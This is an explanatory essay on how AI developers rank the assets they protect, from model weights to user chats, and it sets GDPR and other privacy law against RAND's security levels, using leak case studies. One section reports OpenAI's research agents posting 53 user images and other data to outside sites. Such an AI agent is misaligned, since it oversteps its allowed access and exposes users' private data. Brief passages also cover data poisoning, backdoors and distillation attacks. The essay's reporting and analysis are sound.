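# Privacy law as a third reason for ranking user data among the assets AI developers protect

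## What do AI developers protect, and for which three reasons?

Outsiders would like to steal AI developers' digital assets, which include trained models, research know-how, software, training data, and user data. Strict security costs money and slows research, so developers rank these assets and put the tightest controls on the highest-ranked ones.

Two reasons usually determine how AI developers rank the assets they protect. The first is commercial, since a rival who obtained an asset could take the company's customers or catch up with its technology. The second is public safety, since a thief could run a powerful model with its safeguards removed. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, described both in a report on protecting AI models from theft. According to the report, the commercial motive had always existed, and the wider public gained a stake because of concern that future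 models could threaten national security.

Both reasons rank the model itself at or near the top. Data-protection law adds a third reason, which reverses much of that ranking. A thief would learn almost nothing about building a dangerous system from a million stolen chats, but the chats could expose the illnesses, debts and affairs of the people who typed them. Laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute, require companies to secure such records to protect those people.

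### The five assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The weights of the most capable models take up terabytes. They are the product of everything the developer spent on computing, data and research, which is one reason RAND made weights the sole subject of its 2024 report. At the time, training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).

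Algorithmic insights are techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes model architectures, training methods, ways of cleaning data at scale and techniques for running a finished model faster. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, without doing any research. Stolen insights are useful only to a thief who has the computing power, data and engineers to apply them, but that thief can apply them to every later model as well.

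Code is the software that trains, tests and serves the models. It overlaps with insights, because a training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the heads of the people who devised it. Training data is the text, images and other material that a model learns from. Developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND noted, and much of it is therefore not exclusively theirs.

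The last asset is user data, meaning the information that users give an AI service or that the service records about them. It consists of conversation logs, uploaded files, memory stores and account details.

### Where user data sits and who touches it

A message takes much the same path through every service, though the details differ. Suppose a user uploads a blood-test result to a chat assistant and asks what it means.

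The app sends the request to the developer's application servers, which check the login against an account database. This database holds the user's name, email address and subscription, and usually the devices and network addresses the user signs in from. The uploaded file goes into bulk storage. The service extracts its text and often keeps a second, searchable copy so that the assistant can find passages later. An application server then assembles the prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, text from the file and entries from the memory store. The memory store holds facts about the user that the assistant reuses across conversations. It is small, but a few dozen lines may include a person's job, children's names and diagnosis.

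The assembled prompt goes to the inference servers, which hold the weights and compute the reply. These servers need the user's text only while they process it, though they may cache it briefly. The application stores the lasting copy, the conversation log, in a database so that the user can reopen the chat later. Weights and user data are therefore on the same machines only briefly and are otherwise kept in different systems, so protecting one does not automatically protect the other.

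Many people and programs handle user data. To monitor for misuse, meaning dangerous or forbidden use, automated classifiers scan messages and staff review some of the conversations the classifiers flag. Support agents look up accounts, and engineers investigating a fault may find fragments of prompts in error logs. If the developer trains on conversations, some of them become part of the training data, which is a separate asset. Outside firms also handle user data, including the cloud company that stores the databases, payment and email providers, and sometimes contractors who label conversations by hand. Backups create further copies of the data.

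User data is harder to lock away than model weights. RAND argued for concentrating on weights partly because they are practical to protect. Most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the whole file freely, so a company can put a copy-resistant interface in front of it. But a chat history has to reach its owner in readable form, on any phone, over the open internet.

### Three rankings from one question

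Who gets hurt if a thief takes this asset? Each ranking starts from a different answer.

The commercial ranking orders assets by how much their loss would harm the company, through lower revenue or a smaller competitive lead.

The safety ranking orders assets by the large-scale harm that their theft or sabotage could cause the public, including people who may never have used the service. Much of the concern is proliferation hazard, the risk that theft of an asset gives others a dangerous capability they lacked. Sabotage also counts, because an attacker who corrupts training data might plant a flaw in a model that millions of people rely on.

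As data-protection law requires, the privacy ranking orders assets by how much the people they describe could be harmed if a stranger read the records.

The last question also changes what counts as a serious theft. Someone who copies one per cent of the conversation logs of a service with a hundred million users may have every chat of a million people, whereas one per cent of a weights file contains almost nothing that will run.

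### Personal data, controllers and processors

The GDPR protects personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A conversation stored under a random account number is still personal data if the company or someone else could trace it to a person by means they could reasonably be expected to use. The data can also relate to someone other than the user, such as a colleague whose email the user pastes into a chat.

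A party's duties for that data depend on whether it is a controller or a processor. A controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An AI developer can hold either role, and often holds both on the same day and with the same model.

The developer of a consumer chat app is the controller because it decides what the app stores and for how long, whether the assistant builds up memories, and whether conversations go into training. A business API (application programming interface) lets another organisation's software send requests to the model. If a hospital uses one to build an appointment assistant, the hospital decides why patients' messages go to the model. The developer is then a processor, because it computes the replies under a contract and on the hospital's instructions.

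A developer's role depends on how it uses the data, whatever role the contract gives it. If it began to train its own models on the hospital's traffic, for its own purposes and without instructions, it would become a controller for that use. Both roles carry a duty to keep the data secure, but most duties towards the patients themselves fall on the controller. A leak in the business case also carries a commercial risk that the consumer case lacks, because the messages are the confidential records of a large paying customer, who can move to another developer.

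### RAND's security levels

After ranking its assets, a company still has to decide how strong the protection should be. Much of the AI field uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report for this. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, with each level defined by the strength of attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
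| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

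Each level includes the measures of those below it, and the burden rises steeply from one level to the next. SL2 requires applying good industry practice without gaps. Protection against threats from the company's own staff begins at SL3. In 2024, RAND judged that developers could not yet reach SL5 and expected them to need help from the national security community to do so. The levels describe what it takes to stop a given attacker, but they don't specify which assets deserve the effort.

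In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. Their insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, cover the same five classes of attacker but add to the measures for weights, because know-how spreads through documents, screens and conversation. Six of the 44 lines of attack in their catalogue are new, including coaxing a secret out of a researcher in conversation and reading it over someone's shoulder.

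They also state that a company may reasonably protect weights and insights at different levels, depending on how valuable and how exposed to attack it judges each to be. Their example is a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. Such a company has created protection tiers, which are classes of assets grouped by the set of security controls they receive.

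The passage covers only those two assets, but a company could apply the same reasoning to a chat database, whose value and exposure it can also judge. The company would then have to specify to whom the data is valuable. A memory store that is worth little to a competitor may matter a great deal to the person it describes, and a company that considers only its own loss will put the store in a low tier.

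### User data in the weight-security literature

RAND's 2024 report states that it covers only model weights. Its chapter on scope acknowledges that the confidentiality of other components matters too, and names model architecture, training data and source code, but not user data. The report's security benchmarks do cover what users type, as a possible attack on the model. At SL3, the developer monitors and blocks potentially malicious queries, both automatically and manually, and limits how many requests a single set of credentials can make.

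Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for the top of the scale. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants leading developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Their preliminary draft, dated March 2026 and posted as a paper in May, has four kinds of critical asset:

- frontier models that the developer designates as needing SL5 protection
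- research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities
- inputs
- outputs

The list includes inputs and outputs, such as a customer's prompt and the reply, but the stated reasons for including them concern the model rather than user data. Attackers could use inputs to poison a model or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for behaviour the attacker wants. They could use outputs to copy the model or work out how it functions.

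The guidance that the task force wrote does not address harm to the people who use a service. The word "privacy" appears throughout the document because the draft reprints controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose catalogue treats security and privacy together. The task force itself brings up privacy statutes in an appendix of open questions, where it asks whether strict laws in California and Illinois leave room for monitoring employees.

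The omission makes sense given the standard's purpose. Its main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, when a model is more valuable for that internal work than for serving customers. The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks and no publicly accessible components, so a consumer chat service and its logs have to be hosted elsewhere. It would be a mistake to read the draft's asset list as a full inventory of what a developer should protect.

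Protection built for weights can be a poor fit for user data. One of the central controls is a hardware limit on the rate at which data can leave the enclaves that hold the weights, so that copying an enormous file would take impractically long. Thiergart and colleagues note that this depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. One person's memory store may take up only a few kilobytes, so it would pass under any limit loose enough to let ordinary replies through. Staff vetting has a similar gap. The draft assigns employees to five sensitivity levels by their access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure, but doesn't mention access to customers' conversations.

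### The five assets under each reason

The following table is the author's illustration, with 1 for the asset that most needs protection. Several of the rankings are debatable. A developer whose methods are far ahead of its rivals' might rank insights above weights in the commercial column, because a method outlasts any one model. User data ranks fourth in that column, but a company that sells mainly to hospitals and banks could justify ranking it second. Its last place in the safety column is easier to defend, though the chats of an official or a weapons scientist could be useful to a hostile state.

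| Asset | Commercial ranking | Safety ranking | Privacy ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1. A rival could run the finished model without paying to train it. | 1. A thief could use its full capability at once, without safeguards. | 3. A model can reproduce scraps of personal data from its training. |
| Algorithmic insights | 2. Competitors could apply them to every later model. | 2. Well-equipped actors could build dangerous systems of their own. | 5. They describe methods and hardly ever people. |
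| Code | 3. It would spare a competitor much engineering work. | 3. Theft speeds up imitation, and tampering could disable safeguards. | 4. It contains few personal records, but passwords left in it may open databases that do. |
| Training data | 5. Much of it is public or for sale. | 4. Poisoned data could plant hidden flaws; theft alone adds little. | 2. Scraped pages and reused chats describe real people. |
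| User data | 4. A leak brings fines and lost customers but hands rivals no technical lead. | 5. It gives a thief little dangerous capability. | 1. It records what identifiable people confided and uploaded. |

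## What does data-protection law require for chats, uploads and memories?

User data ranks first in the privacy column because, under the GDPR, the security a company owes depends on the harm a failure could do to people. The regulation's general duties apply to chat logs as they do to a dentist's records, and they bind companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it. About ten of its 99 articles determine most of what a developer must do with chats, uploads and memories. The official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

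### What a developer may keep

Article 5 sets out the principles. Data minimisation requires a company to collect and use no more personal data than it needs for its purpose. Under storage limitation, it must delete the data or make it anonymous once it no longer needs it for that purpose. Integrity and confidentiality requires appropriate security against intruders, accidental loss and damage. The controller must comply with all the principles and be able to prove that it does.

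Minimisation and storage limitation both depend on the purpose for which data is held. Letting a user reopen an old chat justifies storing it until the user deletes it, but doesn't justify leaving a second copy in an error log. Memory stores are harder to assess because a developer could describe their purpose as personalising the assistant and then justify almost any entry. Article 5 limits this by requiring purposes to be specific and explicit, but it doesn't define how specific they must be.

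Article 25 requires the controller to build these principles into a system both when planning it and when running it. By default, the controller must process only the data that each purpose needs, which limits how much it collects, how long it stores the data and who can see it. A share button that put chats on the open web unless the user changed a setting would almost certainly break this rule.

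Article 9 singles out special categories of data:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone
- health
- sex life and sexual orientation

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits a company from processing sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies. For a consumer chat service, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. But users volunteer sensitive information whether or not the developer wants it. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the EU Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive. On that reasoning, a single sentence about a diagnosis could bring an entire conversation under Article 9, although the case concerned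 tracking across websites and apps rather than text that people type to an assistant.

The list of special categories leaves out much information that could hurt someone if exposed, such as debts, passwords, a planned resignation or a quarrel with a spouse. A developer that gave strong protection only to those categories would miss this information.

### When the developer works for another organisation

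Article 28 governs arrangements like the hospital's appointment assistant, in which the developer is a processor. The hospital may choose only a processor that offers sufficient guarantees of security, and the two must sign a binding contract. The contract requires the developer to act only on the hospital's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality and submit to audits. The developer must also help the hospital handle breaches and patients' requests. When the service ends, it must delete or return the data, as the hospital chooses.

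A developer that stores the hospital's messages with a cloud company needs the hospital's authorisation, must bind the cloud company to the same obligations the developer has to the hospital, and remains fully liable to the hospital if the cloud company fails to meet them.

In *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned that the AI industry's terms "provider", "developer" and "deployer" don't correspond to the legal roles that determine who has which duties. It advised institutions to work out the legal roles case by case and record the result.

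### How much security is enough?

Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to ensure a level of security "appropriate to the risk" and lists what they must weigh when choosing that level.

The state of the art means protection that is currently available and known to work. This standard changes over time, so login security that was good in 2020 may fall short in 2026. It also depends on what the technology allows. A messaging app can encrypt messages so that its servers never hold readable text, but most chat assistants can't, because the model needs readable text to compute a reply. The developer can still encrypt the stored copies and keep the keys in a separate system.

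Cost is also a factor, so a company needn't buy every available safeguard. On the usual reading, though, a company can use cost to choose between measures, but not to justify protection that is too weak for the risk. A start-up that can't afford to secure a million conversations about health has a reason to store fewer of them.

The article then lists the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The nature of free text makes it riskier than a form with fixed fields, because nobody knows in advance what people will write. Scope includes the number of people and the length of the record. Context includes whether the users are children and whether the company presents its assistant as a confidant. Purpose matters because fewer people handle a chat that only its author can reopen than one that contractors label for training.

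The remaining factor is the likelihood and severity of the risk to people's rights and freedoms. Likelihood depends on how exposed a system is and how many attackers would want its contents, while severity depends on what a breach would do to the person. A severe harm can justify strong measures even when it is unlikely. The regulation's preamble gives examples of harm, including discrimination, identity theft, financial loss, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's own data, which the Court of Justice of the EU (2023) quoted when it ruled on a hacked tax agency.

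All of these are harms to the person. The factors don't include the developer's lost revenue or the chance that a thief could build a dangerous model. If two databases cost the same to protect and are equally exposed, the one whose contents could hurt people more needs stronger protection. Article 32 therefore produces the privacy ranking, though it never lists assets in order.

The article lists measures such as encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing, each required only where appropriate. Unlike RAND's SL1 to SL5, the article doesn't specify which attackers the defences must stop. A developer could comply fully and still lose its chat logs to a foreign intelligence service, because the article requires only proportionate measures.

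### What does a breach prove?

The tax-agency case, C-340/21, tested that point. In July 2019 the media reported that intruders had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that data on millions of people was on the internet, according to *Cybercrime* (2023), the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling. One woman sued for about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse her data, though she didn't claim that anyone had. The Bulgarian courts asked the Court of Justice how to decide such claims.

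SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarised the answers in *CJEU rules that fear of a possible misuse of personal data*. A court can't infer from the intrusion alone that the security was inadequate. It has to examine the security measures, and the controller has to prove that they were appropriate. The controller isn't automatically excused if criminals caused the breach. Fear of misuse can count as damage, even if the misuse never happens.

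A hacked developer therefore doesn't lose automatically, but it has to produce evidence. Under the judgment, the court first identifies the risks that the processing created and their possible consequences for people, then checks whether the developer's measures suited those risks. A company that never assessed what its memory store could reveal would struggle at the first stage, however good its firewalls were. Claimants must show that they suffered damage, and if the damage they claim is fear, the national court must check that the fear is well founded.

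### Duties before and after a breach

Some of that evidence should exist before launch. Article 35 requires the controller to carry out an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. This specifically includes large-scale processing of special categories of data, such as health data. A chat service with millions of users will receive many health questions even if it doesn't invite them. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and lists the risks to users and the safeguards. If the risk would still be high with the safeguards in place, the controller must consult the regulator before processing starts.

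Article 33 requires a controller to notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. The controller may not become aware until months after the intrusion. It needn't report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must keep a record of every breach. A processor must tell its controller about a breach without undue delay.

Article 34 also requires a company to tell the affected people when the risk to them is likely to be high. The company may skip this if the stolen data was unreadable, for instance because it was encrypted. Encryption helps when a thief copies a backup without the key, but not when an intruder logs in with an employee's account, because the system decrypts the chats for that account.

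Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from an infringement can claim compensation from the controller. Processors are liable only if they broke duties that apply specifically to them or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. The Court of Justice has ruled that the damage needn't reach any minimum level of seriousness. Small individual awards could therefore add up to a large sum after a leak affecting millions of users.

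Article 83 sets two ceilings on fines.

| Ceiling, whichever amount is higher | Main breaches involving user data |
|---|---|
| €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover | Product design (Article 25), processor contracts (28), security measures (32), breach notices (33 and 34), impact assessments (35) |
| €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover | Basic principles (Article 5), special categories (9), users' rights such as access and erasure, defying a regulator's order |

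The percentages set the ceilings once turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceilings would be €400 million and €800 million.

Security falls under both rows, because Article 32 carries the lower ceiling and the principle of integrity and confidentiality in Article 5 carries the higher one. A regulator that finds a breach of both for the same processing can fine up to the higher ceiling but can't add the two together. In setting the amount, it must consider how many people the failure affected, what damage they suffered and what kinds of data were involved.

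### Four records under the same test

Suppose a developer stores the following four records. The assessments are the author's own.

An ordinary chat, such as a request for help with a spreadsheet formula, is personal data because it belongs to an account, though a stranger could do little with it. Encrypted storage and sensible limits on staff access would be enough to protect it, and a leak of that one chat might not need reporting. But it sits in the same database as every other chat, and the developer could sort harmless chats from sensitive ones only by scanning them all, which is itself processing of sensitive data. In practice, the whole database therefore needs protection suited to the most sensitive material it is likely to contain.

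If a user describes symptoms of bipolar disorder and asks whether to tell an employer, Article 9 applies. The user could lose a job if the chat leaked, so the severity is high and the developer would probably have to notify both the regulator and the user. A chat may also describe someone else. A daughter who asks about her father's dementia gives the developer his health data without his consent, and her own consent can't replace it.

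How much of an uploaded contract the GDPR protects depends on the contract. In a supply agreement between two companies, the prices and delivery terms may be the most valuable part, but the GDPR protects little beyond the names and signatures, because the rest isn't about a living person. Trade-secret law and the customer's contract with the developer have to protect those terms. The GDPR covers more of an employment contract, which contains a salary, a home address and perhaps bank details that a fraudster could use. If a company uploaded it through a business account, the developer probably holds it as a processor and owes the security that Article 28 requires.

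The memory store may be the most sensitive of the four. A thief would have to search through a year of stolen chats, but a memory store is already a summary. It may also contain facts the user never stated. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests (C-184/20), the Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveals a special category counts as that category, so a memory entry such as "shops for prenatal vitamins" could be health data. Article 32 also covers unauthorised alteration. An attacker who changed an entry about a drug allergy could affect the assistant's advice for months.

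A developer that applied the test honestly would therefore give the memory store and the chat about illness its strictest protection, and the employment contract slightly less.

### Does removing names take data outside the law?

Developers often reduce the risk by pseudonymising data, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately. Anyone with the key can reverse this, whereas truly anonymous data can't be traced back to a person and falls outside the GDPR.

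The leading ruling on the difference is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), from September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the collapsed Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key. Some of the commenters complained that the agency hadn't told them Deloitte might receive their comments, and the EDPS decided that it should have. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

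The Court of Justice held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so the comments were personal data in the agency's hands. It also held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people it relates to. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when the controller collects it, and depends on whether the controller can identify them. The agency therefore had to mention Deloitte, even if Deloitte couldn't identify the commenters. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

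An AI developer that stores chats under random codes must therefore still meet all its duties of security, minimisation and breach notice as long as it holds the table that links codes to accounts. A research partner that receives only the coded chats might be in Deloitte's position, but conversations are much harder to disguise than short comments about a bank. A user who mentions a small employer, a rare illness and a daughter's school may be identifiable from the text alone. Pseudonymisation is still worth doing, because many of the chats are harder to exploit if a thief takes them without the table.

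### The proposal to report fewer breaches

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing some of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would extend the deadline for notifying regulators of a data breach from 72 to 96 hours and focus the duty on higher-risk incidents.

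The Council of the EU, which represents member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reported that it keeps both changes, so companies would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so. High risk is already the threshold for telling the people affected. Companies would still have to report a leak of chats about illness, but perhaps not a leak of a few hundred mundane ones.

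The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, would still require companies to assess and document each breach they don't report. It also calls for a common EU list of circumstances that indicate a high risk. But a regulator would learn that a company had misjudged a breach only by inspecting the records or receiving a complaint, and an AI company may be slow to establish what was in a million stolen conversations.

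Pseudonymised data is more contested. The Commission proposed to redefine personal data so that the definition would depend on whether each holder of the data can identify the person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this change and kept the existing wording. According to Cornelißen, they instead added a new Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify the person. Processors would remain fully subject to the GDPR.

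EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, had objected to this approach in March in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026). It argued that companies in one processing chain could reach different conclusions about the same dataset, leaving individuals and regulators unsure which rules applied. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, called the Commission's holder-by-holder test right in principle. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the same data can already be personal for one holder and not for another, so EDRi's objection is partly to existing case law. The new article would still matter because companies would rely on it more readily than on a judgment about a bank.

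The package would also amend the GDPR to state that developers may rely on their legitimate interests to process personal data for AI, and would add an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident. The Council's May draft stated that this exception shouldn't cover sensitive data collected through users' prompts. Under that draft, a developer would still need another exception, such as explicit consent, to process the chat about bipolar disorder.

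None of this is law yet. Diario Sabemos stressed in November that the 72-hour rule still applies (*Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations can start only after that. Agreement may not come easily. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. In *Ranking* (2026), its analysis of the Parliament's debate, the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online tracking.

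News reports also use the name Digital Omnibus for a separate amendment to the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems. That amendment, in force since July 2026, postpones some of the Act's deadlines but doesn't change when a company must report a leak of personal data.

### The United States and Singapore

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 32 for companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices. A developer that promises strong encryption and doesn't provide it has deceived its customers. Even without a broken promise, poor security can be unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no wider benefit outweighs. Like the European test, this one weighs harm to people against other considerations. The sanctions are weaker than Europe's at first,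 because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and seeks penalties if the company violates it.

California goes further by letting residents sue when poor security allows a thief to take certain unencrypted data. They can claim between $107 and $799 each per incident without proving a loss, so a breach affecting a million Californians could cost at least $107 million. But most of an ordinary chat log isn't covered, because the right applies only to listed kinds of data, such as an email address with its password, or a name with a bank login or medical information. The medical category covers a person's medical history and a professional's treatment or diagnosis, so it might not include someone's guess about their own symptoms.

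California rules in force since January 2026 also require annual cybersecurity audits. They cover companies that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, and companies with revenue above roughly $26 million that handle the data of at least 250,000 residents or the sensitive data of at least 50,000. A large consumer chat service would easily qualify. The auditor may be an employee but must be independent, and examines safeguards including encryption, access controls and staff training. Companies with more than $100 million in revenue must complete their first report by April 2028.

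Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act requires "reasonable security arrangements", which is close to the European idea of proportionate protection. The maximum fine is S$1 million or, for companies with a local turnover above S$10 million, 10% of that turnover. That percentage is higher than the GDPR's, but it applies only to turnover in Singapore. A company must notify the regulator within three days of concluding that a breach is reportable. A breach is reportable if it is likely to cause significant harm or if it affects at least 500 people, however harmless their data. Regulations list data that automatically meets the harm test, including a person's name combined with their wages or certain diagnoses. A leak of 500 users' spreadsheet questions would therefore be reportable in Singapore, whereas under the Council's proposal a company in the EU could probably record it internally without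 reporting it.

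## How much harm can leaked user data do, and to whom?

Six leaks help to test whether user data deserves its first place for privacy and its last place for safety.

| Incident | What leaked | People affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Chat titles, names, email addresses and partial payment details | For payment details, about 1.2% of paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window | Caching fault |
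| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Chat histories, software keys and internal logs | Unknown | Database open to the internet without a password |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and rough locations of OpenAI's API customers, but no chats | Not published | Intruder at a supplier |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | 300 million messages, with complete chat histories | More than 25 million | Misconfigured cloud storage |
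| ChatGPT images, disclosed September 2026 | 53 images that users had uploaded | Unknown | OpenAI's own AI agents posted them online |
| 302.ai, October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | Unknown | Storage open to the public, probably by accident |

### How the data got out

According to PlainAI's *When AI leaks*, a caching error in the 2023 case briefly put some users' chat titles in other users' sidebars and also exposed limited account details. OpenAI patched the error within hours. Even a title can be revealing, because ChatGPT writes it from the contents of the chat.

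Fortune (2025) reported that the cloud-security firm Wiz found DeepSeek's open database "within minutes" of starting to look. Anyone else who found it could have read the chat histories and taken full control of the database, including altering or deleting records.

Chat & Ask AI is an app that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher who goes by Harry told 404 Media that almost anyone could get into the app's storage as an authenticated user. He said this exposed 300 million messages, of which he analysed a sample of one million. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that he found the same flaw in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he scanned.

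302.ai is also an intermediary. Researchers at the security news site Cybernews found its files in a publicly accessible storage bucket, and some of the chat logs contained dates of birth and home addresses. The files also included conversations between a sex-doll manufacturer's customers and its support chatbot (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026), and those customers had probably never heard of 302.ai.

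None of these three exposures required a skilled attacker. Restricting access to a database is ordinary industry practice, which RAND's scale already requires at SL2, whereas the debate about weights mostly concerns state-backed teams at SL4 and SL5. Two of the three companies were intermediaries, so even if a developer secured its own chat database perfectly, the same conversations could still leak from an app built on its API.

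An intruder breached Mixpanel, which supplied web analytics to OpenAI, and copied data about people who used OpenAI's API website. The data contained no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. The main danger was phishing, since emails that greet customers by name and mention their OpenAI accounts could persuade some to hand over their API keys.

### Known and probable harm

No confirmed case of fraud, blackmail or dismissal resulting from any of the six leaks has become widely known. Cybernews found no sign that criminals had downloaded the 302.ai files. The argument that user data is dangerous to the people it describes therefore rests mainly on what the records contain.

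That evidence is strong on how severe the harm can be. The Chat & Ask AI messages included requests for help with suicide, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). The database stored each user's complete history in one place, so a blackmailer would not have had to piece it together. Uploaded files can do more harm than messages. *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records* (Cluley, 2024) describes an open storage bucket belonging to an Indian company that helps businesses build chatbots. A criminal could use a passport scan to open accounts in the passport holder's name.

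Some of the people at risk have never used the service. Besides users' relatives and colleagues, they include people depicted in deepfakes, some of whom were exposed by a leak from the image generator GenNomis. Tom's Guide's *AI image generator's data leak exposed thousands of prompts* warned that badly secured files of this kind can become "a repository of harm". Someone depicted in a fake sexual image may not know that it exists until it leaks.

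The incidents give much weaker evidence of likelihood, because nobody has followed a large group of exposed users to see what happened to them.

### How 53 images left OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so a stranger would normally have needed the exact address to open one. Hosting companies removed most of the images, but some were still online when OpenAI announced the leak, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026).

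The 53 user images that OpenAI's agents leaked came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Nobody had broken into the chat database. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI prepares such data by removing account details, then using software called Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI does not train on business or API data unless an administrator opts in.

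The prepared data goes into OpenAI's research systems, where agents work with it during training and testing. Some of those agents could also use outside services and sent data to them. Most of that data didn't come from users, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The agents had access to the images because OpenAI treated them as safe training material once it had removed the identifying details.

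Removing account details from a picture doesn't change what it shows, and a face or a prescription label could still identify someone. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) cited three people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that some personal details might survive the cleaning. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the images identified real people, so outsiders can't judge the harm. It also said it couldn't link the images to accounts, which means it couldn't warn affected users individually.

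### Could stolen logs help a rival copy the model?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, which targeted coding and the use of software tools.

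In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including those three, of copying American models in this way. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) concludes that distillation makes developing a leading model much faster and cheaper. Some of the detail looks unreliable. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

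Anthropic also argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so distillation could spread dangerous capabilities. This is plausible because a copier has little reason to reproduce refusals. But Anthropic presented no tests of the copied models, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

None of this copying required stealing user data. OpenAI disrupted a similar campaign in July 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot AI but did not publish evidence. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the people behind the campaign worked through the model itself and never accessed stored user conversations.

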